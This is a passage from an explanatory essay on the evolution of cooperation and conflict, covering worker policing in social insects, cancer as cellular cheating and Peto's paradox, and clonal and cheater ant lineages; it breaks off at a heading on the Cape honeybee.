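Workers in a large colony far outnumber the queen, so without policing they would lay almost all the male eggs. That would double a male's genetic value relative to a new queen's, because all his daughters could pass on his genes, instead of only those who become queens. A worker's own son would be worth 2 × 1/2 = 1 to her. If she is related to her sisters by *r*, another worker's son would be worth 2 × *r*/2 = *r*, the same as a sister who becomes a queen.

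A worker who starts laying gains 1 − *r* for each male of another worker that she replaces with her own. But laying workers do little else, so the colony raises fewer males and fewer queens, each worth *r* to her. The gain and the loss balance when the ratio of layers to working workers is (1 − *r*) to 2*r*. The share of workers that lay is then

(1 − *r*) / (1 + *r*).

For a honeybee, with *r* = 0.3, this is 0.7/1.3, or 54%.

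If the queen dies and the colony fails to replace her, it can raise only a last batch of males. A worker that lays eggs then reduces the number of males the colony raises, but not the number of queens, and the share of workers expected to lay rises to 1 − *r*. Workers also stop policing each other, so these colonies show roughly what workers do when nobody interferes.

| Species | Queen's mates | With a queen: expected without policing | With a queen: observed | Queen lost: expected | Queen lost: observed |
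|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeybee | about 10 | 54% | 0.01–0.1% | 70% | 36% |
| Common wasp | about 2 | 33% | 1% | 50% | 25% |
| Paper wasp *Polistes chinensis* | 1 | 14% | 14% | 25% | 25% |

While the queen is alive, far fewer honeybee and common wasp workers lay eggs than expected. Relatedness alone cannot explain this, since it is lower in these two species than in the paper wasp. When the queen is lost, a third of honeybee workers can lay eggs.

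The model is less accurate on exact numbers. It predicts about twice the share of laying workers that researchers found in queenless honeybee and common wasp colonies. This may be because it treats each extra laying worker as reducing the colony's output by the same amount, when the real losses may grow more steeply. The perfect match for the paper wasp may be partly luck, because the 14% is for colonies without policing, but Ratnieks and Wenseleers report that queens of this species kill up to 70% of the workers' eggs.

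### Why policing makes it pointless to lay

Wenseleers, Hart and Ratnieks worked out how thorough policing must be before no worker gains by laying. Take a hive of 35,000 workers where the queen lays male eggs 25 times as fast as a laying worker would. If a share *S* of worker-laid eggs survives, the first worker to lay replaces *S*/25 of the queen's sons with her own. Each replacement gains her 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4. By giving up work, she also reduces the colony's output of brothers (worth 1/4) and sisters (worth 0.3) by one part in 35,000. She gains overall only if

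*S*/25 × 1/4 > (1/4 + 0.3)/35,000,

which means that *S* must be above about 0.16%. Policing has to destroy more than 99.8% of worker-laid eggs to remove the incentive completely. In the European hornet, with about 400 workers to a nest, 97.7% is enough, because a colony that small notices the loss of one worker's labour more.

Honeybee policing destroys 98% or 99% of workers' eggs, slightly less than the threshold, which fits with the very small number of workers that still lay. The rest show what Wenseleers, Hart and Ratnieks call acquiescence, meaning that selection has favoured workers who do not try to lay. Over many generations, workers who spent their time laying eggs that others ate left fewer copies of their genes than workers who looked after the brood, so no worker has to learn this restraint from losing her own eggs.

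If this is right, species with more effective policing should have fewer laying workers. Wenseleers and Ratnieks (2006), in *Enforced altruism in insect societies*, compared ten species and found that they do. The ten included the honeybee, in which nearly all worker-laid eggs die and at most one worker in a thousand lays, and *Polistes chinensis*, in which far more of the eggs survive and about one worker in seven lays.

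In the same comparison, when colonies had a queen, more workers laid eggs in species where workers were more closely related to each other. Close relatives have less to gain from policing, so more of their eggs survive, which explains why the result looks like the opposite of Hamilton's rule. In colonies that had lost their queen, policing stopped too, and fewer workers laid eggs in species with more closely related workers.

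Wenseleers and Ratnieks used only ten species: the honeybee, one paper wasp, and eight hornets and yellowjackets. Those eight are close relatives and may share habits for reasons unrelated to policing, so the sample is effectively smaller than ten. But shared ancestry does not easily explain the reversal, since it occurs in the same species.

### Other explanations for eating eggs

Pirk and colleagues proposed in 2004 that honeybee workers eat each other's eggs just to remove eggs that would not hatch. Studies comparing hatching rates in honeybees have had conflicting results on whether worker-laid eggs hatch less often than queen-laid eggs. Ratnieks and Wenseleers reject the proposal on two other grounds. Honeybees leave dead queen-laid eggs alone, but they should remove those too if they are clearing out dead eggs. Colonies without a queen also typically raise large numbers of workers'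 sons, so many worker-laid eggs must be viable.

Colony efficiency is a stronger rival explanation for policing. Laying workers burden the whole colony. In the prairie yellowjacket, researchers never saw them forage, and when active they mostly laid eggs or harassed other workers. Wenseleers, Helanterä and colleagues cite three wasp species in which queenless colonies with laying workers were only 50% to 75% as productive as colonies of the same size with a queen. If policing prevents such losses, workers could gain from it even when the queen has mated only once and they are more closely related to each other's sons than to hers.

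Hammond and Keller tested the two explanations against each other. If relatedness determines who produces the males, workers should produce more of them in species where they are more closely related to other workers' sons than to the queen's. Across 50 species, they found no significant relationship, and the trend was slightly in the opposite direction. Workers were more closely related to other workers' sons in 43 of the species, yet in 30 of those they produced less than a tenth of the males.

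Hammond and Keller also looked at variation within species. Workers of the ants *Formica exsecta* and *Leptothorax acervorum* can adjust the colony's sex ratio to suit their relatedness, but they do not seem to use relatedness in deciding whose sons to raise. Hammond and Keller concluded that the harm worker reproduction does to the colony was the main reason species differ.

Ratnieks and Wenseleers reply with a larger analysis. Across 90 species, workers' sons made up 14% of males where workers were more closely related to each other's sons than to the queen's, but only 0.14% where the reverse was true. Across 48 species, worker policing was also more common where workers were more closely related to the queen's sons. Both results held when the researchers accounted for the evolutionary relationships among the species.

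Given the hundredfold difference, relatedness probably does matter, but it cannot be the whole explanation. European hornet queens mostly mate once, yet their workers still police each other. Bumblebee queens also typically mate once, but the source of males varies between species. In the buff-tailed bumblebee, the queen produces most of them, while *Workers dominate male production in the neotropical bumblebee Bombus wilmattae* reports that workers do so in a Central American species. Some workers may police for their own benefit, since in certain species the workers that eat eggs also lay their own.

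All of these explanations except hygiene assume that a worker could gain by laying eggs. Some workers have also evolved ways to evade policing. Cape honeybee workers lay eggs that other bees fail to remove, perhaps because the eggs smell like a queen's. Workers of two Asian honeybee species enter unrelated colonies that have lost their queen, where policing has stopped, and lay there.

### Who becomes a queen in stingless bees

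A female larva usually spreads more copies of her genes as a queen than as a worker. But honeybee workers, like worker ants, control the larvae's food, and only about one larva in 10,000 becomes a queen. In an early model cited by Ratnieks and Wenseleers, 56% would become queens if larvae could choose.

In stingless bees of the genus *Melipona*, female larvae come close to choosing whether to become queens or workers. Queens are no larger than workers, and all females grow up in identical cells, which workers stock with food and then seal. The workers therefore can't keep a larva from becoming a queen by underfeeding her.

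Ferreira, Alves and colleagues (2024), in *Toward greater realism in inclusive fitness models*, compiled data from 21 *Melipona* species and found that 9.65% of females become queens, compared with 0.07% in honeybees and the stingless bees where workers control the food. A *Melipona* colony needs only one or two new queens a year, and the surplus queens can't work or start colonies alone. Workers kill most of them or chase them out soon after they emerge.

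This is a clear case of individuals harming their colony in their own reproductive interest. A larva that becomes a queen has a small chance of inheriting a colony, while the whole colony loses the work she would have done. The larvae would still not benefit if all of them became queens, because they are full sisters and a colony with too few workers cannot produce swarms for them to lead.

Earlier models predicted a balance with 14% to 20% of females becoming queens, about twice what biologists observed. Ferreira and colleagues traced the error to the assumption that a colony with 10% fewer workers in each generation produces 10% fewer swarms. Workers also die, so part of each new generation only replaces losses, and producing 10% fewer workers cuts growth by more than 10%. At typical birth and death rates, a colony stops growing when 45% of females become queens. The corrected model predicts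 an average of 9.97% for eight well-studied species, against 8.39% observed. The prediction's uncertainty range is wide (4.9% to 13.5%) but lies entirely below the older predictions.

Another stingless bee, *Schwarziana quadripunctata*, lies between these extremes. It raises full-sized queens in large cells, but about 0.6% of the larvae in the small worker cells develop into dwarf queens. Worker cells are so numerous that dwarfs make up 86% of the queens a colony produces, but workers kill most of them, so dwarfs head only 22% of colonies. Wenseleers, Hart and Ratnieks calculate that a dwarf has less than 5% of a normal queen's chance of surviving to head a colony. Most larvae in worker cells would therefore gain little by trying to become queens.

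### Voluntary and enforced altruism

Ratnieks and Wenseleers call altruism voluntary if natural selection would favour it without coercion, and enforced if it depends on coercion. A worker bee that never lays eggs may be an enforced altruist even if no other bee has ever coerced her, because the policing of her ancestors' eggs caused natural selection to favour restraint.

Most colonies contain both voluntary and enforced cooperation. In the model, 46% of honeybee workers would go on working without any policing because they are helping relatives. In real queenless colonies the figure is about 60%, and with a queen and effective policing it is over 99.9%. Kinship therefore explains much of the work in a hive, but not why so few workers compete with the queen by laying eggs. Although policing is important today, Ratnieks and Wenseleers find little evidence that coercion created the first workers.

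Hobbes was wrong that bees live together without any coercive power, but largely right that they have no ruler. The main exceptions are species with small colonies, such as bumblebees and paper wasps, where the queen can patrol the nest and eat workers' eggs. Even there her power is limited, and bumblebee workers sometimes kill her.

Larger colonies depend more on the workers, although the queen still has some influence. In *Reproduction and signals regulating worker policing under identical hormonal control*, Oi, Brown and colleagues (2020) describe chemicals from common wasp queens that both suppress workers' reproduction and mark the queen's eggs, so that workers can distinguish them from worker-laid eggs, which they destroy. Wenseleers, Helanterä and colleagues doubt that such chemicals force workers to be sterile. They think workers use them to detect whether a queen is present and then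 act in their own interest, which would explain why so many start laying when she is gone.

In a honeybee hive, any worker can eat an egg laid by another. A larger colony has more workers that could lay eggs, but it also has more workers to find those eggs, and no one has to organise the search.

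## Cells in a body: why most cooperate and some become cancers

Honeybee workers gain by destroying each other's eggs because they are only distantly related to each other's sons. The cells of a body rarely conflict in this way, because they all descend from one fertilised egg and are almost exact genetic copies of one another. An adult human has about 30 trillion of them. But DNA copying is never perfect, and a cell that picks up the wrong few mutations can multiply until it kills the body.

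### Starting from a single cell

The first multicellular bodies formed when a cell divided and its daughters stayed attached to it. Bourke points out that these bodies were small and took only a few divisions to build, so their cells had almost no mutations and no separate interests. Bourke concludes that conflict played no part in the origin of multicellular life.

By Bourke's definition, a body faces a trade-off between growing strong and producing eggs or sperm, although people sometimes call this a conflict. Food that goes into muscle can't go into eggs, but muscle cells and egg-forming cells have the same genes, so the same division of the food is best for both.

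Starting from one cell also limits what later mutants can do. Suppose 10% of an animal's egg-forming cells carry a mutation that makes cells multiply at their neighbours' expense. If each offspring grows from one cell, about a tenth of the offspring consist entirely of mutant cells and the rest have none (leaving the father's genes aside). The mutant cells have no normal neighbours to exploit, and a body made only of mutants will probably fail. But if each offspring grew from ten cells picked at random, 65% of offspring would start with at least one mutant cell. The mutants could then multiply among the normal cells and make up a larger share of the next generation. Some amoebae build bodies from cells that come together, but an animal that reproduces sexually goes through a one-cell stage every generation.

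Some older conflicts had to be resolved before cells could cooperate this well. Mitochondria, which supply a cell with energy, descend from bacteria that once lived independently and still have their own DNA. Most animals inherit mitochondria from only one parent, which prevents two unrelated sets from competing inside the same cell.

### Body cells divide, but their lines end

Body cells can reproduce. The lining of the human gut replaces itself every few days, and a skin cell may have thousands of living descendants. But body cells ordinarily leave no descendants that outlive the body. Early in development, a human embryo sets aside a small group of cells, called the germline, that will give rise to eggs or sperm. The remaining cells are called the soma. A mutation in a skin cell may spread through the skin for decades, but the person's children will not inherit it.

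Body cells generally still have the genes needed to make a new individual. For example, gardeners can grow a whole willow from a twig. Dolly the sheep, born in 1996, developed from an egg whose nucleus researchers had replaced with one from an adult sheep's udder cell. In the udder, that cell could only have produced more udder cells.

Bourke describes one hypothesis, from Reeve and Jeanne, about why a separate germline evolved. If most cell lines in a body have each acquired 100 mutations but one has acquired only 10, two ordinary lines differ by 200 mutations, while an ordinary line differs from the slow-mutating line by only 110. Each ordinary line is therefore more closely related to the slow-mutating line than to the other ordinary lines. If it cannot produce the next body itself, it does best when the slow-mutating line does. Larger bodies need more cell divisions and so acquire more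 mutations, which could have favoured setting the germline aside early.

### Four controls

Mutations are inevitable, so genetic identity alone cannot keep the cells of a large body cooperating. The body also needs ways to stop cells from multiplying when they shouldn't.

The most direct control is on cell division. A normal cell divides only when it receives the right signals, and it pauses if its DNA is damaged. It can also stop dividing permanently, which biologists call senescence. The protective ends of its chromosomes, called telomeres, shorten as it divides. In the early 1960s, Leonard Hayflick found that human connective-tissue cells grown in a dish stopped dividing after about 50 doublings. An enzyme called telomerase can rebuild telomeres, and most human cancers switch it on. Rodent species over 10 kg keep telomerase largely switched off in their body cells, according to *Towards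 a more robust comparative oncology* (Dujon, Biro and colleagues, 2025).

Cells can also kill themselves as a normal part of development. Human fingers, for example, separate because the cells between them die. The same process removes many cells that are infected or have badly damaged DNA. A gene called *TP53* helps to trigger both this self-destruction and pauses in cell division, and many cancers have lost it. Humans inherit two copies of the gene, one from each parent, while elephants have about 20.

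Neighbouring cells provide a third control. Many cells stop dividing when they are crowded. The cells of the naked mole rat, a rodent that rarely gets cancer, are unusually sensitive to crowding. Many cells also die if they lose contact with the surrounding tissue. Signals also make cells specialise, and a fully specialised cell, such as a neuron, usually can't divide again.

Finally, the immune system destroys some abnormal cells. Most cells display fragments of their own proteins on their surface, and immune cells kill any cell whose fragments look foreign. Worker ants similarly kill infected pupae, which they detect by smell. People who take immune-suppressing drugs after an organ transplant get cancer at about twice the usual rate. But much of the excess is in cancers caused by viruses, and a weakened immune system also controls viruses less well.

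The immune system can also make cancer worse, because tumours often benefit from the inflammation that an immune response causes (Aktipis, Boddy and colleagues, 2015, *Cancer across the tree of life*). The review lists five kinds of cooperation that cancers disrupt: restraint in dividing, orderly cell death, division of labour, the sharing of resources, and upkeep of the material between cells. Tumours disrupt the sharing of resources, for example, by causing new blood vessels to grow towards them.

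### How a mutant gains inside the body

Natural selection needs only variation, inheritance and differences in reproduction. Cells in a body have all three, since they mutate, pass their mutations to their daughter cells when they divide, and divide at different rates.

For example, suppose that each time a stem cell, which supplies replacements for a tissue's worn-out cells, divides, it produces either two new stem cells or two specialised cells that eventually die. Normally the two outcomes are equally likely, so the number of stem cells stays about the same. If a mutation raises the chance of two new stem cells to 52%, the mutants leave 2 × 0.52 = 1.04 stem cells per division on average. After 100 rounds of division, one mutant has an average of 1.04<sup>100</sup>, or about 50, stem-cell descendants.

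Individual mutants vary widely around this average. About 92% die out because their first few descendants all happen to specialise. The few that survive 100 rounds have more than 600 stem-cell descendants each. In real tissues, limited space slows this growth. A cell also typically needs several mutations that disable different controls before it becomes cancerous. The next mutation is more likely to occur in a large clone (cells descended from the same mutant) because there are more cells in which it can happen.

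A mutation that makes cells ignore a signal to stop dividing can spread through a tissue even if it shortens the person's life. Bourke explains this conflict between cell and body in terms of relatedness. A cancer cell shares nearly all its genes with the body's eggs or sperm, but not the mutated versions that drive its growth, so its relatedness to them for those genes is zero.

### Mutant clones in healthy tissue

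If selection favours some mutants inside the body, they should spread in healthy people as well as in cancer patients. Since 2015, researchers have been able to look for them by deeply sequencing small samples of normal tissue. *Somatic mutation and clonal expansions in human tissues* (Martincorena, 2019) describes how clones with mutations in well-known cancer genes colonise the skin and oesophagus as people age.

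Martincorena and colleagues sequenced 844 samples of oesophageal tissue from nine donors aged 20 to 75, none of whom had oesophageal cancer. *Commonalities and differences in the mutational signature and somatic driver mutation landscape* reports that cells had several hundred mutations each in the donors in their twenties and more than 2,000 in those in their sixties. Depending on the donor, 12% to 80% of cells had a mutation in *NOTCH1*, a gene that helps cells to specialise, and 2% to 37% had one in *TP53*.

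*A clinically annotated post-mortem approach to study multi-organ somatic mutational clonality* reports that about 15% of cells in healthy skin have *NOTCH1* mutations and 5% have *TP53* mutations. Skin, which is damaged by sunlight, has about ten times as many mutations overall as the oesophagus. But cancer genes are mutated far more often in the oesophagus, according to *Mutations in normal tissues*, so the number of mutations alone cannot explain how far clones, the groups of cells descended from a mutated cell, spread.

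Some large clones may have no advantage and may simply be older. In the stem-cell example, a clone with ordinary 50:50 odds that survives for 100 rounds has about 53 stem cells on average, while one that survives for 20 rounds has about 12. In *Homeostasis limits keratinocyte evolution*, Schenck, Kim and colleagues (2022) simulated human skin and argued that many of its mutations are common simply because they occurred early in life.

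However, age does not easily explain the *NOTCH1* clones in the oesophagus. *Targeting notch signaling pathway in esophageal cancer* reports that the nine donors had 2,055 mutations in the protein-coding part of the gene, 98% of which changed the protein. Silent mutations, which leave the protein unchanged, occur just as early in life, so roughly a quarter of the mutations should have been silent if they had spread by luck alone.

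A mutation can also help cells spread through a tissue without causing cancer. The same review reports mutations in the *NOTCH* genes in about 66% of normal samples but only 15% of samples from the most common type of oesophageal cancer, although 26% of one group of 43 patients with advanced disease had *NOTCH1* mutations. *Notch1 mutations drive clonal expansion in normal esophageal epithelium* found that losing the gene helps cells take over normal tissue but makes tumours grow less well. These mutant cells may therefore do the body little harm, and might even protect it.

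Clones in the blood have a clearer link to disease. In 2014, Siddhartha Jaiswal and colleagues studied blood DNA from 17,182 people. They rarely found large clones with cancer-related mutations in people under 40, but found them in 9.5% of people in their seventies and 18.4% of those aged 90 or over. People with such a clone were about 11 times as likely to develop a blood cancer, though most never did because blood cancers are rare.

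### Whether larger animals get more cancer

A larger animal has more cells in which a cancer could start, and a longer-lived one gives each cell line more time to acquire mutations. The epidemiologist Richard Peto observed in 1977 that humans have about 1,000 times as many cells as mice and live more than 30 times as long, yet do not have a vastly higher risk of cancer. This became known as Peto's paradox. Within a species, size does seem to matter, since taller people get more cancer than shorter people and larger dogs get more than smaller dogs.

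Several recent studies have used zoo records to compare species.

| | Animals | What the researchers counted | Relationship with body size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincze, Colchero and colleagues (2021), in *Cancer risk across mammals* | 191 mammal species | Deaths to which cancer contributed | No clear relationship |
| Compton, Harris and colleagues (2023), in *Cancer Prevalence Across Vertebrates* | 292 species of mammals, birds, reptiles and amphibians | Tumours found after death | Small rise, for malignant tumours only after adjusting for length of pregnancy |
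| Butler, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for Peto’s paradox in terrestrial vertebrates* | 263 species from the same groups | Tumours found after death | Rise for all tumours and for malignant ones |

Vincze and colleagues had survival data for 110,148 animals, including post-mortem records for 11,840. The share of deaths involving cancer ranged from zero in 47 species to 57% in the kowari, a small Australian marsupial. A species twice as heavy as another had an expected cancer risk just under 3% lower (3.71% rather than 3.82%, for example), but the difference was not statistically significant. Diet mattered more, and mammals that eat other mammals had the highest rates.

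Compton and colleagues examined 16,049 post-mortem records and found malignant tumours in about 10% of mammals, 4% of birds and reptiles, and an even smaller share of amphibians, averaged across species. In their model, the malignancy rate rises by 0.68 percentage points for every tenfold increase in body mass among species with equally long pregnancies. A three-tonne elephant is five tenfold increases heavier than a 30-gram mouse, a difference in mass that would add 3.4 percentage points.

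Butler and colleagues used much of the same data with a different statistical model and declared the paradox false. Compton, Vincze and colleagues (2025), in *Paradoxical indeed*, replied that Peto had never claimed that cancer was unrelated to body size. His puzzle was why larger animals did not have enormously more cancer, and a modest rise does not resolve it. Simons (2025), in *Peto's paradox's relevance is off the scale*, makes the same point. In a further letter, *Divergent understandings in comparative oncology*, Compton, Boddy and colleagues (2026) called Butler's statistical model "deeply flawed", arguing that it wrongly treats tumour counts as additive.

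There may be too little data to settle how large the effect is. If two out of 40 dead animals had cancer, the true rate for the species could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 16%, and many species in these studies have only about 40 records. Zoo animals also eat, exercise and breed differently from wild ones. When Dujon and colleagues reanalysed several datasets, they found that malignant tumours in mammals became slightly more common with body mass but deaths from cancer became slightly less common, and they consider the paradox unresolved.

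But both sides of the dispute accept that large animals get far less cancer than their number of cells would suggest if each cell were as risky as a mouse's. Butler and colleagues estimate that the Asian elephant has the malignancy rate expected of an animal a tenth of its size. This is probably because larger species have evolved stronger controls on their cells. A body can therefore grow to trillions of cells without most of them becoming cancerous, provided that selection on whole bodies keeps improving those controls.

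### Cancers that outlive their original body

A cancer usually dies with its host, but a few have survived by spreading from one animal to another. The cancer cells themselves pass to the new host and grow there, unlike in cervical cancer, where a virus passes between people and each patient's tumour grows from her own cells.

The oldest known transmissible cancer spreads between dogs, mostly when they mate. In 2019, Adrian Baez-Ortega and colleagues compared tumours from 546 dogs around the world and concluded that they all descended from one animal that lived between 4,000 and 8,500 years ago. That dog's cells have kept dividing long after its death. The tumour cells differ genetically from the dogs they now live in, which shows that they did not arise from their hosts' own cells.

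Tasmanian devils have two contagious cancers, which they pass on by biting each other's faces. Biologists first saw the disease in 1996 and discovered the second cancer, which arose independently, in 2014. The disease usually kills the animal, and some local populations have fallen by more than 80%. Cells of the older cancer display very few of the surface molecules that immune cells use to recognise foreign tissue, which helps them survive in unrelated devils.

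Clams, mussels and cockles get a similar blood cancer, probably from cancer cells drifting through seawater. Aktipis and colleagues mention reports of such cancers in 15 bivalve species, with rates as high as 95% in some softshell clam populations, but in early 2015 nobody had established where the cells came from. Later that year, Michael Metzger and colleagues showed that cancer cells from softshell clams in New York, Maine and Prince Edward Island were nearly identical to each other and did not match the clams carrying them. Later studies found several other such cancer lines in bivalves, including one that had crossed from one species into another.

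These cancers show that a body cell's line usually dies with the body because its cells have no way to reach another one. A line that can spread to new bodies can continue for thousands of years without eggs or sperm. In a sense, the dog tumour has become a single-celled parasite that still has most of a dog's genes.

### Is cancer a form of cheating?

Many biologists describe cancer cells as cheaters because these cells use the blood supply and protection that other cells provide but don't keep to the same limits. Aktipis and colleagues define cheating as breaking shared rules in a way that gives the cell a reproductive advantage. They found cells that failed to specialise properly in every form of multicellular life they examined, including plants and fungi.

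The comparison helps to explain why bodies have so many overlapping controls and why cancer generally becomes more common with age. It also explains why cancer drugs often stop working. A drug that kills 99.9% of a tumour leaves behind the cells that happened to resist it, which then multiply with less competition.

But cancer differs from egg-laying by worker bees in its evolutionary history. A worker's ovaries and egg-laying instincts evolved because some of her ancestors left offspring by using them. A human tumour has no such history, because its cells descend, through the fertilised egg and the parents' germlines, from cell lines that served their bodies well enough to be passed on. Its harmful mutations arose within one lifetime and usually disappear when the patient dies, so the next patient's tumour has to evolve again from normal cells.

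For this reason, it is a mistake to call cancer a strategy for reproducing at the body's expense, and Aktipis and colleagues explicitly avoid this. Selection inside a body can still produce short-lived adaptations, such as resistance to a drug. *Principles of cooperation across systems* suggests that selection among groups of cancer cells might even favour cooperation, with some cells producing growth signals that help the others. But selection inside a body has only years or decades to act, whereas the body's controls evolved over hundreds of millions of years.

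Transmissible cancers are the cancers most likely to have real adaptations, since they have had time to evolve as independent organisms. But Baez-Ortega and colleagues found little evidence that selection still favours new mutations in the cancer that spreads between dogs. Most of its recent changes seem to be due to chance.

Many cancer cells can therefore reasonably be said to cheat their neighbours, as long as the word doesn't imply a plan or an inherited design. It fits the *NOTCH1* clones in a healthy oesophagus less well. They outcompete other cells, but that is cheating only if they also harm the body.

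### Whether a cell has a goal

A skin cell that kills itself after severe DNA damage protects the body, and the mechanism appears designed to do this. But nothing suggests that the cell has any idea of the body or of its own death, so we have no good reason to think it has a goal in the ordinary sense.

In *The Computational Boundary of a "Self"* (2019), Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University, proposes defining any agent by the range of events, in space and time, that it can measure and try to affect. A bacterium deals with the sugar concentration around it over the next few minutes, while a person may worry about the climate a century from now. Levin argues that cells joined by electrical and chemical signals can pursue larger goals together than any of them could alone, such as building a limb of the right shape.

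Tissues can reach the same result by different routes. In an experiment by Michael Levin's group, tadpoles with eyes and jaws in the wrong places still grew into frogs with largely normal faces, because the parts moved along unusual paths until they were roughly where they should be. If the parts had followed a fixed list of movements, the frogs would have been as abnormal as the tadpoles.

Levin explains cancer as a shrinking of this range. If a cell stops receiving its neighbours' signals, it goes back to feeding and dividing like a single-celled organism, and treats the rest of the body as its environment. On this view, a cancer cell has a smaller self than a normal cell but is no more selfish. In 2013, Brook Chernet and Levin put human cancer genes into frog embryos and found that changing the voltage across cell membranes reduced the number of tumour-like growths, even though the cancer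 genes remained active.

That result supports the claim that electrical signals help control growth. It doesn't show that the cells had goals, because hormones and growth factors also control growth and we can explain their effects as ordinary chemistry. Levin's definition also covers very simple devices, such as a thermostat, which measures the temperature and acts to return it to a set point. He accepts that a thermostat has a minimal kind of goal. If so, a cell can have a goal just by correcting certain errors, without being able to want something different from what the body needs.

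The philosopher Fred Adams has criticised similar claims about bacteria and plants. He argues that cognition requires both information processing and states that mean something to the system that has them. A thermostat's metal strip bends as the room cools, but the thermostat doesn't believe the room is cold.

Levin's best reply comes from flatworms, which can regrow a lost head. His group briefly disrupted the electrical connections between cells in pieces of worm. Some pieces grew into worms with one head and apparently normal anatomy, but when the group cut these worms again in plain water, about a quarter of the pieces grew two heads. The worms' tissues had evidently stored something about the body they would build after an injury, and that body differed from the one they had. This is closer to representing an outcome than anything a thermostat does. But the stored pattern belonged to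 the tissue as a whole, so even if we call it a goal, it was not any single cell's goal.

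## Ants that are clones and amoebae that are not

Conflict is common among worker ants and rare among body cells, most likely because body cells are almost genetically identical. But cells also differ from ants in other ways, such as having no brain and being unable to leave and join another body. Biologists have studied two groups that allow a fairer test: ants that are as closely related as body cells, and cells that are as genetically mixed as the members of an ordinary society.

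### Raider ants that kill their own clones

The clonal raider ant, *Ooceraea biroi* (formerly *Cerapachys biroi*), lives underground in colonies of a few hundred and raids the nests of other ants for food. It has no queens, and every worker can lay eggs. In most ants an unfertilised egg becomes a male, but in this species it becomes a female almost identical to her mother.

Kronauer, Tsuji and colleagues (2013), in *Non–nest mate discrimination and clonal colony structure in the parthenogenetic ant*, analysed DNA from 225 workers in 22 colonies on the Japanese island of Okinawa. No colony contained more than one clonal lineage. In nine colonies all the workers matched at every genetic marker, and in the other 13 some workers differed slightly. The researchers put the average relatedness within colonies at 0.99, measured as the share of marker genes that two nestmates have in common, without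 the usual comparison with the population. By the same measure, two ants of the more common lineage from different colonies would score about 0.93, but nestmates are clearly very close to being clones.

Raider ant workers can reproduce, but by Hamilton's rule they should have almost no separate interests, because a nestmate's daughter carries practically the same genes as a worker's own. Frank's model likewise puts the expected competition among them at 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

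Yet raider ants sometimes kill their nestmates. Several workers drag an ant out of the nest, hold her spread-eagled, and bite and sting her for hours or days.

To find out why, Teseo, Kronauer and colleagues watched 11 laboratory colonies for 13 months (*Enforcement of Reproductive Synchrony via Policing in a Clonal Ant*, 2013). A colony normally alternates between about 18 days of staying inside to lay eggs and about 16 days of foraging for the larvae. The team recorded the timing of 167 attacks, and 85% took place in the foraging phase, when no ant should be laying.

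The team also dissected 201 victims. Of these, 92.5% had four to six ovarioles, the tubes in which eggs develop, compared with only about 5% of ants in a normal colony. Of 198 attackers, 93.4% had two. The victims' ovaries were as developed as those of normal egg-layers in the laying phase. Most victims were about a month old, so they had probably just reached the end of their first laying phase and failed to stop.

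Larvae normally stop the ants from developing their ovaries. The team set up 16 experimental colonies, took the larvae away from half of them, and three days later moved larvae from one group of colonies to another. Ants without larvae developed their ovaries, while the presence of larvae suppressed ovary development. The victims were therefore ants that had not responded to this signal.

Teseo and colleagues then checked whether the victims belonged to a separate lineage that was exploiting the others. In eight colonies, victims, attackers and uninvolved ants were identical at all six to eight markers tested. Two more colonies contained two genotypes that differed by a single gene copy, but neither genotype was more common among the victims. A test of so few markers could miss a mutation elsewhere in the genome, but the researchers estimate that nestmates attack between 0.09% and 0.9% of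 all ants, which seems too many for new mutations to explain. They think most victims have the same genes as their nestmates but differ in how active those genes are.

A honeybee worker can gain by replacing another worker's egg with a queen's, even if the colony raises no more brood. In a colony of clones that gain disappears, because every ant is equally related to every daughter. An ant therefore gains by killing a nestmate only if the colony would raise fewer offspring with her alive. Teseo and colleagues argue that it would, because ants that lay at all times would eventually destroy the colony's cycle. Their evidence is indirect. An ant can produce eggs within five to nine days when there are no larvae, so a colony without the cycle could lay more, yet such colonies have not taken over. They did not measure how a colony fares if it leaves these ants alone.

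The killing may also have begun in a sexually reproducing ancestor, where it did settle genetic conflicts, but that would not explain why the ants still do it. Oldroyd's commentary on the finding, *Social Evolution* (2013), also attributes the killing to the economics of the colony. A follow-up by the original research group, *Dysfunctional reproductive physiology, and not reproductive activation, triggers policing in experimental colonies* (2013), concluded that the ants react to something wrong in a nestmate's physiology rather than to egg-laying itself. This fits the first study, in which victims had a mix of surface chemicals unlike that of normal ants in either phase.

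Raider ants therefore conflict with the five-step argument in two places. They can all reproduce, but this gives them almost no separate interests. They still kill each other, because a malfunctioning ant can harm the colony even if she has nothing to gain from it.

### A lineage of ants that does not work

Another queenless ant, the Japanese species *Pristomyrmex punctatus*, shows what can happen when different clones share a nest. In most colonies, every female lays eggs when young and works outside when older. Some colonies also contain larger ants, which have more ovarioles and do little except lay eggs.

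These large ants could be equivalent to queens. If they had the same genes as their smaller nestmates, a worker would pass on her own genes by feeding them, just as a skin cell does by supporting the ovaries. Genetic tests ruled this out for many of the large ants by showing that they belonged to a distinct lineage made up entirely of large ants. The lineage arose within the species, and its members clone themselves. *Persistence of the single lineage of transmissible 'social cancer'* (Dobata, Sasaki and colleagues, 2011) estimated that it had lasted for between 200 and 9,200 generations. This is surprising because theory predicts that cheating lineages should be short-lived.

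In *Public goods dilemma in asexual ant societies*, Dobata and Tsuji (2013) tested what the cheater lineage gains and how it harms other ants. They compared cheaters living with workers to cheaters living only with each other. In mixed groups, the cheaters survived better and had more offspring than the workers. Groups of only cheaters produced no offspring. Ryukyu Shimpo's newspaper report on the experiment, *Researchers find that ants that do not work live longer* (2013), adds that the workers died sooner because they also had to do the cheaters' share of the work, and that the cheaters' offspring did not work either.

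Economists call this a public goods dilemma. Each individual does better by not contributing, whatever the others do, but everyone does badly if nobody contributes. Among the ants, selection favours cheaters within a colony but also favours colonies without cheaters.

The cheater lineage can survive only if it reaches new colonies before it ruins the old ones, as the contagious cancers of dogs and Tasmanian devils reach new hosts. *Colony introduction assays to study nestmate discrimination of the ant Pristomyrmex punctatus* describes an experiment in which researchers put marked ants into other colonies, filmed them, and checked on them after an hour and after a day. Only 6.7% of the cheaters got in. Host workers attacked them much as they attack any stranger, and the cheaters seemed to have no special way of getting past them.

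Cloning does not guarantee that a species will have workers, either. In *Every ant is a queen in this parasitic species*, Simms describes *Temnothorax kinomurai*, an ant species made up entirely of queens that clone themselves, with no workers or males. It survives by taking over the colonies of other ants.

### The Cape honeybee

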